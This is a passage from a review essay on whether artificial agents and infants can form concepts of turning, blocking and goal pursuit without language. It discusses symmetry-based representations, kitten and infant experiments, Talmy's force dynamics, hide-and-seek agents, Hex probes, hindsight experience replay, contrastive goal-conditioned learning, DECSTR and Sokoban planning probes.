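Changing the world and then representing it must give the same result as representing it and then making the matching change in the representation. Each independent kind of change must also affect only its own part of the representation.

The theorem states that an unordered collection of still images is not enough to learn such a representation. To see why, put a clock and a mirror on the blank walls. Photographs of the four walls are the same whether repeated left turns lead from door to clock to window to mirror, or from door to window to clock to mirror. There are six possible circular orders, and a representation that gets the effect of turning right for one of them gets it wrong for the others. The agent needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. (The paper's formula for the number of possible worlds seems to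 count some orders more than once, but the argument needs only one alternative.)

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof doesn't rule out learning from video. A film of the room turning past would show that the clock is next to the door, and would leave out only which command turns the agent which way. The proof also doesn't require the agent to choose its own actions, since a recording of somebody else's actions and their results contains the same transitions.

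Still images may also contain hints that the proof leaves out. If two photographs overlap at the edges, a viewer can guess that they show neighbouring walls. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained one network on still images alone, and it recovered the agent's position correctly except for scale. It did not capture how actions changed that position, so they trained a second network on transitions to learn this.

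Their test world contained a disc that could move left, right, up or down, and that reappeared at the opposite edge when it went over the side. The disc had no heading, and neither did Vicarious' agents, which also moved in four fixed directions. But going round a world that wraps is mathematically like turning round in a circle. The researchers represented each coordinate as a point on a circle, so that a move became a rotation by some angle θ:

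(*x*, *y*) → (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ)

Here *x* and *y* locate the point on its circle. After training on 15,000 transitions, the network learned rotations very close to the ideal ones, with θ about 60 degrees.

The network separated the two coordinates partly because its design reserved a block of the representation for each direction of movement. Without separate blocks, it still learned what each action did but mixed the coordinates together. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also acknowledge that irreversible actions, such as eating something, are not symmetries, and that adding a single object to the world would break the symmetry near it.

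Turning raises a further difficulty for their definition, which assumes that the different kinds of change are independent. An agent that turns left and then steps forward ends up in a different place than if it had stepped forward and then turned left. Heading and position are still separate variables in the worked example, but the effect of a step depends on both.

### Whether the learner has to move itself

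The theorem leaves open whether an animal must make the movements itself. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 on kittens raised in the dark. They put the kittens in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other so that it received equivalent visual stimulation. Afterwards they placed each kitten at a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

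In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had simply made the passive kittens listless. They gave the same kitten active experience with one eye and passive experience with the other. It succeeded on the cliff when using the eye that had active experience and failed when using the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had paid less attention to their surroundings. In their experiment, kittens that watched toy cars race round a track learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one without walking. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not. This counts against the claim that an animal must walk to learn, although the kittens could still move their heads, so they were not motionless in Poincaré's sense.

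In Held's experiments with people, volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They adapted if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Held concluded that the feedback had to come from the activity being relearned. But other laboratories found adaptation in people who moved passively, and some found it in people who did not move at all.

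These studies suggest that moving oneself is a very good way to learn how movement changes what one sees, but probably not the only way. They measured how well animals and people see depth and guide their movements, and a kitten could pass every test through skill alone, without a concept of turning.

### What infants notice when other things turn

Studies of infants mostly test the other half of the concept, turning that infants see rather than perform. Mandler's list of primitives includes path but not rotation, so it isn't obvious that infants should distinguish spinning from travelling.

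In *Preverbal Infants' Attention to Manner and Path*, Pulverman, Song and colleagues (2013) tested 46 infants aged 7 to 9 months. The infants watched an animated starfish move in one manner along one path, such as spinning as it passed under a ball, until they lost interest. The researchers then changed the manner or the path. Infants looked longer after either change, so they could tell apart two manners on the same path and two paths with the same manner.

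This is discrimination, and a concept requires more. *Find your manners* (2012) tested something closer to a concept: whether infants detect what stays the same when other things vary. Infants of 13 to 15 months detected the same manner of movement across different paths. Those of 10 to 12 months did so when the researchers made the paths less prominent. Song et al. (2016) found conditions under which 10- to 12-month-olds could group complex human actions. So the ability to recognise a movement in varied settings seems to develop over several months after infants first notice it.

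Language may already influence these results. Konishi, Brezack and colleagues (2019) tested whether English-learning children group events by the kind of ground a person crosses, a distinction that Japanese verbs make and English verbs do not. Pairing the events with speech encouraged the children to form these categories, but tones did not. Infants who can't yet talk have still heard months of speech, so infant studies can't meet the strictest standard of "without language".

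### Machines that sort their own movements

Several early AI programs were designed to find categories in their own experience. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews many of them. In Paul Cohen and colleagues' Neo (1997), the basic units paired a sense with a value, such as sight-colour with red, and the program combined units that occurred together into larger structures. Michael Rosenstein and Cohen then tried to represent image schemas as two-dimensional maps of activity.

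Around 2000, Cohen and his colleagues Tim Oates and Matthew Schmill applied the same idea to a real wheeled robot. The robot recorded its sensor readings over many short episodes of movement. A program compared the episodes and grouped those in which the readings changed in similar ways, stretching or squeezing time so that a slow movement could match a quick one. The groups largely agreed with those a person made, although nobody had labelled the episodes.

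This is good evidence that a machine can find natural groups of movements without words. But similar sensor histories are a weak basis for a concept of turning. A left turn beside a wall and a left turn in an open hall produce very different distance readings, so a program that sorts by overall similarity might put them in different groups. If the robot also measures its wheel speeds, the data show the turn almost directly.

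A robot can also discover turning from the effects of its motors. David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers (1997) did not tell a simulated robot what its motor signals did. The robot compared how different signals changed its sensor readings and derived a separate control for each way its body could move, one for rotating and one for advancing. Deriving these controls is the step assumed in the worked example.

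Later work on unsupervised skill discovery has agents learn distinguishable ways of behaving without any reward from a task. In DIAYN, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent receives a random skill number *z* and acts. A second network looks at the resulting state *s* and tries to guess the number. The agent's reward is

*r* = log *q*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *q* is the probability that the second network gives to the correct number and *p* is the probability of choosing that number in the first place. The reward is high when the state gives away which skill the agent is using. Simulated robots trained in this way learned to walk and jump.

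Turning fits this method poorly. A left turn that starts at the door ends somewhere different from one that starts at the window, so a left turn can't be recognized from the final view. The agent in the square room would more easily learn "face the door" and "face the window", which each specify a final direction. The method could pick out steady spinning if the state included the agent's speed of rotation, but then the designer would have supplied most of the concept.

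METRA, which Seohong Park and colleagues published in 2023, rewards change instead:

*r* = (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*))·*z*

Here *s*′ is the next state, φ is a learned map of states, and *z* is a direction on that map. The agent earns more reward the farther it travels in the direction *z*. Four left turns bring the agent back to its starting state, so their rewards add up to zero, even though this reward looks better suited to turning.

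Chongyi Zheng and colleagues argued in 2025 that the type of objective DIAYN uses can explain most of METRA's advantage, so the two approaches may be more similar than they seem. AgentGarten's agents, from 2026, also accumulate skills, but they were pretrained on text, so they can't show whether agents learn goal concepts without language.

### Recognising a turn in someone else

The evidence for transfer is better in infants than in machines. Infants about a year old can pick out a manner of movement when the path changes, whereas Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained and tested their network in one simple world. Recombination looks more promising for machines. A network that represents each action as a rotation can apply several rotations in a row to predict the result of a sequence it has never tried. The agent in the square room can do this with its variable *h*.

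To test whether *h* affects where the agent goes, a researcher could add 1 to it while the agent is returning to a known spot. If it does, the agent should set off at a right angle to the correct route. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did not have an agent navigate with their representation. They tested its usefulness by training a classifier to infer which action had led from one state to the next, and found a modest advantage.

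The hardest test is whether an agent can apply the same concept of turning to itself and to others, and Poincaré's account helps explain why. He counts two changes as the same displacement if the same movement undoes them. An observer has to walk round a ball to undo the ball's turn, but only has to turn back on the spot to undo its own. The criterion therefore links one ball's rotation to another's, but not to the observer's own turning. An agent could represent both kinds of turning perfectly and still treat them as unrelated.

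A shared map could make the connection. If the agent represents its own position and heading and those of another agent in the same format on a map of the room, then *h* → *h* + 1 describes a left turn by either of them. The agent can also use the other agent's heading to predict where that agent's next step will take it. Engineers often supply this common format, as they did in hide-and-seek, so success in that game would not show that an agent had worked out the correspondence itself.

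None of these machine experiments tests whether an agent that has learned about its own turning recognises turning in others. A researcher could test this by training a probe on the network's activity during the agent's own left turns, then applying it unchanged while the agent watches another agent turn. When an agent turns left, its whole view slides to the right, and when another agent in front of it turns left, the side it can see also moves to the right. A probe that detected only rightward motion would therefore appear to pass. As a control, the researcher could have the other agent move to the right without turning, because such a probe would respond just as strongly.

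## Blocking

Blocking, unlike turning, requires two objects, one of which stops the other from getting somewhere it would otherwise have reached. A ball that stops at a wall has been blocked only if it would have gone further without the wall, and an observer can't see what would have happened.

### A tendency, an opposing force and an outcome

The linguist Leonard Talmy developed force dynamics, an account of how language treats pushing, stopping and letting. Talmy (2000), in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, starts with two opposed things. The Agonist is the one whose fate is at issue, and it has a tendency of its own, either towards motion or towards rest. The Antagonist pushes the other way. Whichever is stronger decides whether the Agonist moves or stays put, which gives four basic patterns:

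| The Agonist tends towards | Antagonist stronger | Agonist stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Causing motion: wind keeps a ball rolling | Resisting: a shed stays standing in a gale |
| Motion | Blocking: a ridge keeps a log from rolling downhill | Hindering: stiff grass fails to stop a rolling ball |

When the Antagonist is stronger, the outcome is the opposite of the Agonist's tendency and, as Talmy puts it, "would otherwise not occur". When the Agonist is stronger, the same outcome would have occurred without the Antagonist. Blocking is therefore counterfactual, because the ridge blocks the log only if the log would roll without the ridge. Letting is the removal of a block, as when a plug comes loose and water runs out of a tank.

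Two situations can look identical when only one involves blocking. "John doesn't go out of the house" and "John can't go out of the house" both describe a man staying indoors, but only the second implies that he wants to leave and something stops him. Talmy finds the same pattern in descriptions of the mind, where saying that someone refrains from closing a door implies an urge to close it and a stronger urge not to.

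Mark Johnson's image schema for blockage adds the possibility of a detour. A diagram on the website Clean Language, adapted from his 1987 book, uses solid arrows for forces and dotted arrows for what happens to them when they meet each other or a barrier. A crawling baby who reaches a wall may stop or go around it. Talmy's only outcomes are motion and rest, so they don't specify where the baby goes next.

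These ideas belong to everyday thought more than to physics. Wozny lists blocking, letting, resistance and overcoming among the notions that, according to Talmy, have no counterpart in physics. In physics, the log and the ridge push on each other equally, and the description does not focus on what happens to one rather than the other. A network could therefore predict every collision correctly without representing blocking.

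### Putting a number on it

A small grid shows how to measure the difference that an obstacle makes. An agent stands at the left end of a corridor five squares long, and its goal is the right end. Let *n* be the number of steps in the shortest route it can take, and let

R = 0.9ⁿ

with R = 0 if there is no route. R measures how well the agent can reach the goal. The amount of blocking that an object does is then

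B = R(object removed) − R(object present)

This is an illustrative measure, not an established one. The table gives its value for one box in three layouts. The side passage leaves the corridor at the second square and rejoins it at the fourth.

| Layout | R with the box | R without it | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the middle, no side passage | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Box in the middle, side passage open | 0.531 (six steps) | 0.656 (four steps) | 0.125 |
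| Box in the side passage, corridor clear | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |

In Talmy's terms, the box blocks the agent in the first layout, hinders it in the second, and does neither in the third. The box looks the same throughout, so an agent that had learned only to recognise boxes in passages would treat all three alike.

A wall at the bottom of a garden has a high B for any goal on the far side, even if nobody has such a goal. B therefore measures what the wall would block. For the wall to be blocking something now, something must also be heading towards the far side, though it can be something without an aim, such as a rolling ball.

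Suppose a robot with a broken motor stands in front of a closed door. R is zero whether the door is open or shut, so B is zero, which is correct because the door isn't what keeps the robot there. But if the door is open and we treat the fault as the object, removing it by repairing the motor, B is large. People would say the fault prevents the robot from leaving, but hardly that it blocks the robot's way. A block has to make a difference, and it also has to be outside the thing it stops and in its path.

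B also gives the wrong result when there are two barriers. If boxes sit on the second and fourth squares of the corridor, removing either one still leaves the goal out of reach, so each has a B of zero, although together they block the corridor. Counterfactual accounts of causation have the same problem whenever a cause has a backup. One remedy is to calculate B for the agent's next step instead of its final goal. Removing the first box lets the agent move forward one square, which gives a B of 0.9, while removing the second does nothing for an agent still stuck behind the first. This fits the ordinary judgement that the first box is blocking the agent and the second is a backup. Talmy's version avoids the problem in the same way, because it depends on whether the log would have moved, not whether it would have reached the bottom of the hill.

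All these cases need only a tendency and facts about the layout, but a goalkeeper can require more. Once the ball is in the air, the keeper is like any other obstacle, in that the ball would go in if he were removed. Before the shot, he stands in the middle with both corners open, and a calculation that treated him as stationary would find that he blocks neither.

The grid version has a wall with two doors and a defender in the left one. If the defender never moves, the agent walks through the right door. If the defender always reaches the agent's chosen door first, R is zero for both doors. The starting positions are identical in both cases, so calculating B requires predicting what the defender will do. A simple rule, such as "stay level with the agent", may be enough to predict this. Knowing the defender's aim becomes useful when circumstances change, because a defender that wants to keep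 the agent out will also shut a window. Learning that aim by observation is part of the problem of recognising goals in others.

### Barricades in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents had to block opponents that were themselves learning. In the main experiment by Baker and colleagues, each team had one to three agents, and the arena held three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. All the agents used the same network and played against one another, so whenever one team improved, the other had a new problem to solve. Their strategies appeared in this order:

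1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it.
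6. Hiders began to lock every box before building their shelter.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The later stages depended on varied training. When one hider faced one seeker in an arena without walls, and everything started in the same place each time, only two stages appeared.

Door blocking is easiest to see in a simpler arena that has one room in a corner, one or two doors, two boxes and a ramp. Hiders pushed the boxes into the doorways and locked them. When seekers learned to use the ramp to climb over the walls, hiders began pulling the ramp into the room before sealing the doorways.

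An agent with a concept of blocking ought to remove the ramp, since a box in a doorway achieves little if there is another way in. But in the main arena, this kind of defence appeared only about 10 million games after seekers had learned to use ramps. That looks more like trial and error than working out what a barrier is for.

It is also unclear whether the hiders were blocking sight or movement. Their reward depended on staying out of sight, but a box in a doorway blocks both. A test with glass boxes would distinguish the two, because a hider that had learned to keep seekers out would still seal a door with glass, whereas one that had learned to block their view would look for something else.

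In a variant called the food protection game, hiders lost reward whenever seekers collected food. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, and to wall them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. If one agent used boxes to keep opponents both in and out without further training, that would be strong evidence of a general concept, but these hiders learned to trap seekers over roughly 70 billion samples of experience in the new game.

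### Whether the skill carried over

Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks that used the same kinds of object. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents with no earlier training and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states ("explorers" in the table). All the agents then trained on four of the tasks, but for the fifth, a counting task, the researchers trained only a new output on top of the existing network.

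| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes had gone behind a wall on each side | Slightly worse than explorers |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
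| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as untrained agents, reached slightly more slowly |

Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, but this gave them no advantage in building one around a cylinder. On the two construction tasks, agents taken from the first stage of hide-and-seek, before they had used any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. The researchers suggest that the network had mixed its skills together in a way that made them hard to reuse. Another possible explanation is that hiders had learned to put boxes between themselves and a seeker without learning that a box can shield something else.

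The agents coped with some changes without further training. When the researchers raised the number of hiders to between four and six, or the number of ramps to three or four, the hiders' reward declined only gradually. This robustness is useful, but it doesn't test transfer to new appearances, because the objects looked and behaved as they had in training.

### Connecting and blocking in Hex

The hide-and-seek study did not examine the inside of the network. The board game Hex offers a better chance to look for a representation of blocking. Black tries to connect the top and bottom of the board with a chain of pieces, and White tries to connect the left and right. The game can't end in a tie, so stopping the opponent's chain is equivalent to completing one's own.

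Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an agent of the AlphaZero type, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They looked for nine patterns that people teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. A bridge reverses the problem of the second barrier, because if the opponent blocks one cell, the player can still connect the pieces by taking the other.

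For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained probes to detect the pattern from the network's activity. As a control, they trained other probes on boards with the cells shuffled in a consistent way, which preserved the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. Probes generally did better on the real boards, which is evidence that the network represented the patterns. The network also had to learn which cells were neighbours, because its design did not include the layout of the board.

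The researchers also set up positions in which the agent would lose unless it answered each threat correctly. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect. This ability began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search seems to have found the right moves first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search. If so, the representation came from trying moves and seeing what followed, although the search tried them in simulation using the rules of the game.

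The agent did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells where a piece of either colour can't affect the result, so playing there blocks nothing. The fully trained agent still played in dead cells in 25% of the tests. It may still recognise them, because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. They did not test whether the patterns they could read from the network caused its moves. And in every behavioural test of the connecting patterns, the agent might have succeeded just by interrupting a chain that its opponent was about to complete. The second gap matters less for a study of blocking than for a study of nine separate patterns, since interrupting a chain is a kind of blocking, but the tests would then show only one kind of blocking, on one board.

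The first gap matters because a network may not use everything that a probe can read from it. Bush and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing causal evidence for Sokoban. However, they use the label "never" for every square that the agent will not push a box off, so the label does not distinguish squares where a wall stops the box from squares where the agent has no reason to push it.

### Testing the walls of a container

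PixelWorld, Vicarious's grid world, comes closer to this distinction because its agents find out what objects do by moving against them. Hay and colleagues describe containment in terms of what can and can't move relative to a container's walls, so it is closely related to blocking. One trained agent checks for a wall on its right and then on its left to find out whether it is inside a container. In the task with two possible containers, Vicarious describes an agent that climbs into the object on the right, finds a hole, climbs out and enters the other. By the measure above, these containers only hinder the agent, since it can climb over the sides.

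Each agent trained on 50 environments for a task and was tested on 50 new ones. Agents trained with hand-designed lessons classified scenes correctly 84.9% of the time on average, compared with 74.5% for agents that learned each task alone and 79.9% for the image-recognition network. The agents' advantage over the network was especially large in a separate set of tasks about whether an object would move when pushed.

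These tasks bear most directly on blocking, because an immovable object can stop the agent, while a movable one gives way. The agent's view is always centred on itself, so an object it pushes stays beside it whether or not the object moves. To tell the difference, the agent has to push and see whether anything else in view, such as a pixel on the floor, changes position. The researchers built up to this through 11 tasks in six levels, starting with simple ones such as detecting contact with a floor pixel.

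These agents lack one important part of the concept. When something blocks an agent's way, it most needs to represent that it cannot get through. Hay and colleagues asked the agents to bring about a situation only where it was possible, and gave them no way to signal that it wasn't. An agent in a sealed corridor could only keep trying until time ran out.

### Whether any of these agents has the concept

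Hide-and-seek is strong evidence that agents can learn to block others without instruction in words, but weak evidence that they have a concept of blocking, because the skill did not help with the shelter task. The Hex network has readable representations of patterns that matter for connecting and blocking, but nobody has shown that they apply outside Hex. PixelWorld's agents learned whether an object gives way by pushing it, and they reused simple checks in new tasks, but their designers chose the categories. None of these systems has passed all four tests.

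The cases that caused trouble for the measure would be a better test than more games of the same kind. A researcher could train a probe on scenes in which a box closes a corridor, then apply it to scenes with an open side passage, a broken motor or a second barrier. A probe that detected only "box in corridor" or "agent not moving" would misclassify at least one of these scenes. If the probe classified them all correctly, the researcher could activate the representation while the corridor was clear. An agent that used it as a concept of blocking should then take the side passage and expect another agent in the same corridor to do the same.

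## Pursuing a goal

A box that blocks an agent's path to one place can be irrelevant when the agent is heading to another. An agent trained for a single destination never has to learn this difference, but one that can pursue many goals does. The agent with many goals also encounters scenes that count as success under one goal and failure under another, which gives it more opportunity to form a general concept of success.

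### One network, many goals

Training a goal-conditioned agent usually produces both a policy that takes the goal as an input and a function *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* while pursuing goal *g*. The agent can use this function to choose the action with the highest value for its current goal.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, use a very simple reward, which is 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step. For the best possible behaviour, the values satisfy

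*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = E[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′, *g*)]

where *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the next state, and "max" selects the best next action *a*′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of the best that can follow.

An agent learns nothing from such a reward until it reaches its goal by luck. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which each action flips one bit in a row, and the goal is a particular pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping at random will almost never find the right one. A standard learning algorithm could solve the task only with 13 bits or fewer.

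An agent can learn from failed attempts by relabeling their goals. A hockey player who shoots wide of the net has still learned how to hit a net placed further over. Similarly, the agent stores each episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the state it reached as the goal.

Suppose an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor with five squares. Its goal is square 5, and γ is 0.9. It moves right twice and runs out of time on square 3. Under the original goal, both steps earned −1. If every attempt ends like this, the values of all actions drift towards −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction. If the goal is relabelled as square 3, the second step earned 0, which gives

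*Q*(square 2, right, goal 3) = 0
*Q*(square 1, right, goal 3) = −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1
*Q*(square 1, wait, goal 3) = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

The agent now has evidence that moving right is better than waiting when the goal is square 3. Because one network handles all the goals, this evidence can also help it reach square 5, where it has never been. Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved the 50-bit task. A simulated robot arm also learned to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air.

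### Learning which futures are likely

Another approach does without the reward formula. *C-Learning* (2020) treats reaching goals as a problem of predicting future states, and Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, develop the idea into a simpler method. They define the value of an action as the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a random later time, with sooner times more likely:

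*p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) = (1 − γ)(*P*₁ + γ*P*₂ + γ²*P*₃ + …)

Here *P*₁ is the probability of being at *g* after one step, *P*₂ after two, and so on.

Estimating this probability directly is hard when states are images, because there are so many possible images. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train a network to distinguish states that really followed an action from states picked at random out of the agent's experience. One part of the network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, φ(*s*, *a*), and another part does the same for a possible future state, ψ(*g*). The score for the pair is *f* = φ(*s*, *a*)·ψ(*g*), and training raises it for real futures and lowers it for random ones. With perfect training,

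*f*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = log[*p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*g*)]

where *p*(*g*) is how often *g* turns up among the random states. For example, suppose the door of a room makes up 10% of random states, 30% of the states that follow a right turn, and 5% of those that follow a left turn. The right turn scores log 3, or about 1.1, and the left turn scores log 0.5, or about −0.7. An agent that wants to reach the door should turn right.

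*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) applied this method to much deeper networks, without rewards or demonstrations. Performance on simulated movement and manipulation tasks rose 2- to 50-fold, and the deeper networks learned different kinds of behaviour.

These agents do well on all three grades of "without language", especially when they learn from images, because their designers then don't have to list the objects in the scene. But each of their goals is one exact state. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a more recent paper on contrastive learning, still defines the set of goals as the set of states.

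### From an exact state to "stacked"

People rarely want one exact state. Someone who wants a red block on a green one usually doesn't care where on the table the blocks are or which way they face. But an agent whose goal is a picture of the stack on the left side of the table would have to move the stack there even if it were already built on the right.

Andrychowicz and colleagues allow for this by defining a goal as a test, *f*ᵍ(*s*), which gives 1 for states that count as success and 0 for all others. A goal can then be an exact state or any state with a certain property. Relabelling also needs a rule that takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. In the robot experiments, this rule returned the object's position, so the designers had already decided that position was what mattered.

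In principle, an agent that can predict exact states could also evaluate abstract goals. For a fixed way of behaving, the probability of finding the blocks stacked is the sum of the probabilities of all the stacked states:

*p*(stacked | *s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*), summed over every stacked state *g*

But the agent would need to know which states to include in the sum, and that knowledge is a large part of having the concept "stacked".

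### DECSTR

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, the best-known attempt to give an agent abstract goals before it learns language. DECSTR is what *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) calls an autotelic agent, one that sets its own goals and learns to reach them using its own learning signals.

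DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm at a table with three blocks. It describes every scene using two relations, "close" and "above", which Akakzia and colleagues chose because Mandler's work suggests that infants use such relations early. Three blocks have three possible "close" relations, one for each pair, and six possible "above" relations, because either block in a pair can be above the other. Each scene is therefore described by a list of nine ones and zeros. For example, a red block on a green one, with the blue block far away, has a one for "red close to green", a one for "red above green" and zeros elsewhere. Of the 512 possible lists, 35 describe arrangements that the blocks can physically form, including towers and pyramids.

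Each list is also a possible goal, and DECSTR rewards itself when the scene matches the list it is aiming for. It can choose only goals that it has already come across. The program sorts these into five groups by when the agent first encountered them, since harder arrangements tend to turn up later. It then picks group *i* with a probability proportional to

(1 − *C*ᵢ) × |*LP*ᵢ|

The agent practises each group of goals in proportion to (1 − *C*) × |*LP*|, where *C* is its recent success rate on that group and *LP*, its learning progress, is the difference between its recent and earlier success rates. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy goals, up from 85%, and 40% on harder ones, up from 20%. The two groups score 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the agent practises the harder goals 24 times as often. The absolute value makes it return to goals at which it is getting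 worse.

DECSTR learned to produce all 35 arrangements with help from a simulated partner and from its own design. After DECSTR had explored alone for a while, the partner began 21% of episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and half the time it put a block in the gripper. The network's design also made it treat all pairs of blocks alike. Removing the partner, the shared treatment of pairs, the rule for choosing goals, or a built-in symmetry between "A above B" and "B above A" made learning significantly worse.

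For comparison, Akakzia and colleagues trained a version whose goals were exact block coordinates. It reached a 95% success rate after about 708,000 episodes, compared with 1,238,000 for DECSTR. However, this version had learned only to put blocks at given positions, so it often moved them unnecessarily. DECSTR looked for any arrangement that met the goal. On average, it moved the blocks 26 centimetres less and finished 13 steps sooner.

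### Adding language afterwards

DECSTR learned all its skills before it received any sentences. In a second stage, it pursued its own goals while a simulated partner described one change in each episode, using one of 102 possible sentences, such as "get red above green". A separate network learned to propose goals that fitted a sentence. It was trained on 5,000 examples, each with a starting arrangement, a sentence and a final arrangement.

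Many arrangements can usually satisfy the same instruction, and the network learned to generate most of them. For sentences that Akakzia and colleagues had held back from training, 99% of the goals it proposed were correct, and it found 90% of the possible goals. The version with exact coordinates failed completely on new sentences.

Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent to map sentences directly to actions. It learned to move blocks together and apart but never learned to stack them.

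| Test | DECSTR | Agent trained directly on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, first attempt | 89% | 76% |
| One instruction, up to five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Random instructions completed in a row, on average | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Logical combination of instructions, first attempt | 74% | Unable to attempt it |
| Logical combination, up to five attempts | 94% | Unable to attempt it |

DECSTR did better with extra attempts because it could choose a different arrangement that satisfied the same sentence. When two sentences were joined by "and", it kept the set of goals that fitted both. For "not", it kept the known goals that did not fit the negated sentence.

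These results show that an agent can learn a set of abstract goals first and attach words to them later, as Mandler thinks infants do. But every sentence described a change in one of the nine relations that made up the agent's goals, so the second network was learning to translate between two descriptions of the same things. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how easily an agent can attach language to concepts in general.

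### Where the two relations came from

Akakzia and colleagues call the relations "close" and "above" innate because they wrote a program to compute them, so DECSTR never had to discover them. DECSTR therefore fails the design condition for learning without language, much as PixelWorld does. The agent also should not be credited with transfer to new appearances, because if the blocks changed shape, the program would still have to recognise when one was above another.

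Akakzia acknowledges this limit in his essay *The Mandlerian Theory on Prelinguistic Concept Formation*, where he says the aim is to take inspiration from Mandler's mechanism, not to implement it. The choice of relations also follows her theory only loosely, since neither "close" nor "above" is on her tentative list of primitives. One could defend the design by arguing that evolution may have given infants similar relations. DECSTR would then be a reasonable model of what infants do with their first concepts, but it would still not explain how anyone acquires them.

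A successor called GANGSTR uses the same two relations. In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) gave it five blocks, which can form about 70,000 arrangements, and started every episode with all the blocks on the table. GANGSTR mastered the most complex arrangements only when a partner occasionally suggested a goal it could already reach, followed by a slightly harder one. This greatly extends the range of goals, but the designers still supplied the relations.

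Researchers in robot planning have tried to build programs that learn such relations. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez (2018) started with a robot's existing skills and had it form symbols for the conditions under which each skill works and the results it produces. As in Drescher's method, the symbols come from what the robot can do. Tom Silver, Rohan Chitnis and colleagues (2023) had a program use demonstrations of solved tasks to search for relations that would make planning more efficient. It found useful relations that nobody had specified, but people still supplied the relations that described the goals, as well as the grammar for building new ones. Both approaches reduce what the designer must provide, though neither starts from raw experience alone.

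### Plans in a network that nobody taught to plan

An agent could also represent parts of a goal without anyone labelling them. The Sokoban network is the best evidence for this, because probes could read its intended box movements and changing these representations changed its behaviour. Bush and colleagues also asked whether the representations form plans. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using the result to guide behaviour.

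The network had no separate model of the game and learned from 250 million steps of play. It processes each position three times before acting, so the researchers could watch the probes' predictions change along the way. When drawn on the board, the predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grow forwards from a box, others grow backwards from a target, and several can grow at once. In some levels, the network begins with an obvious route that won't work, then replaces it with a longer one or sends a box to a different target.

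The researchers chose these examples for illustration, so they are suggestive at best. Two further results are more convincing. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later actions became more accurate, as they should if the network was using the time to improve a plan. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could read most accurately also tended to solve the most extra levels when given this extra time.

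The network received a grid with separate channels for different features of the board, so its designers had already divided the world into kinds of thing. It also had only one objective, to get every box onto a target. This makes it hard to tell whether the network represents a target as a goal or only as a place where boxes end up. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

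### What a general agent must know about its world

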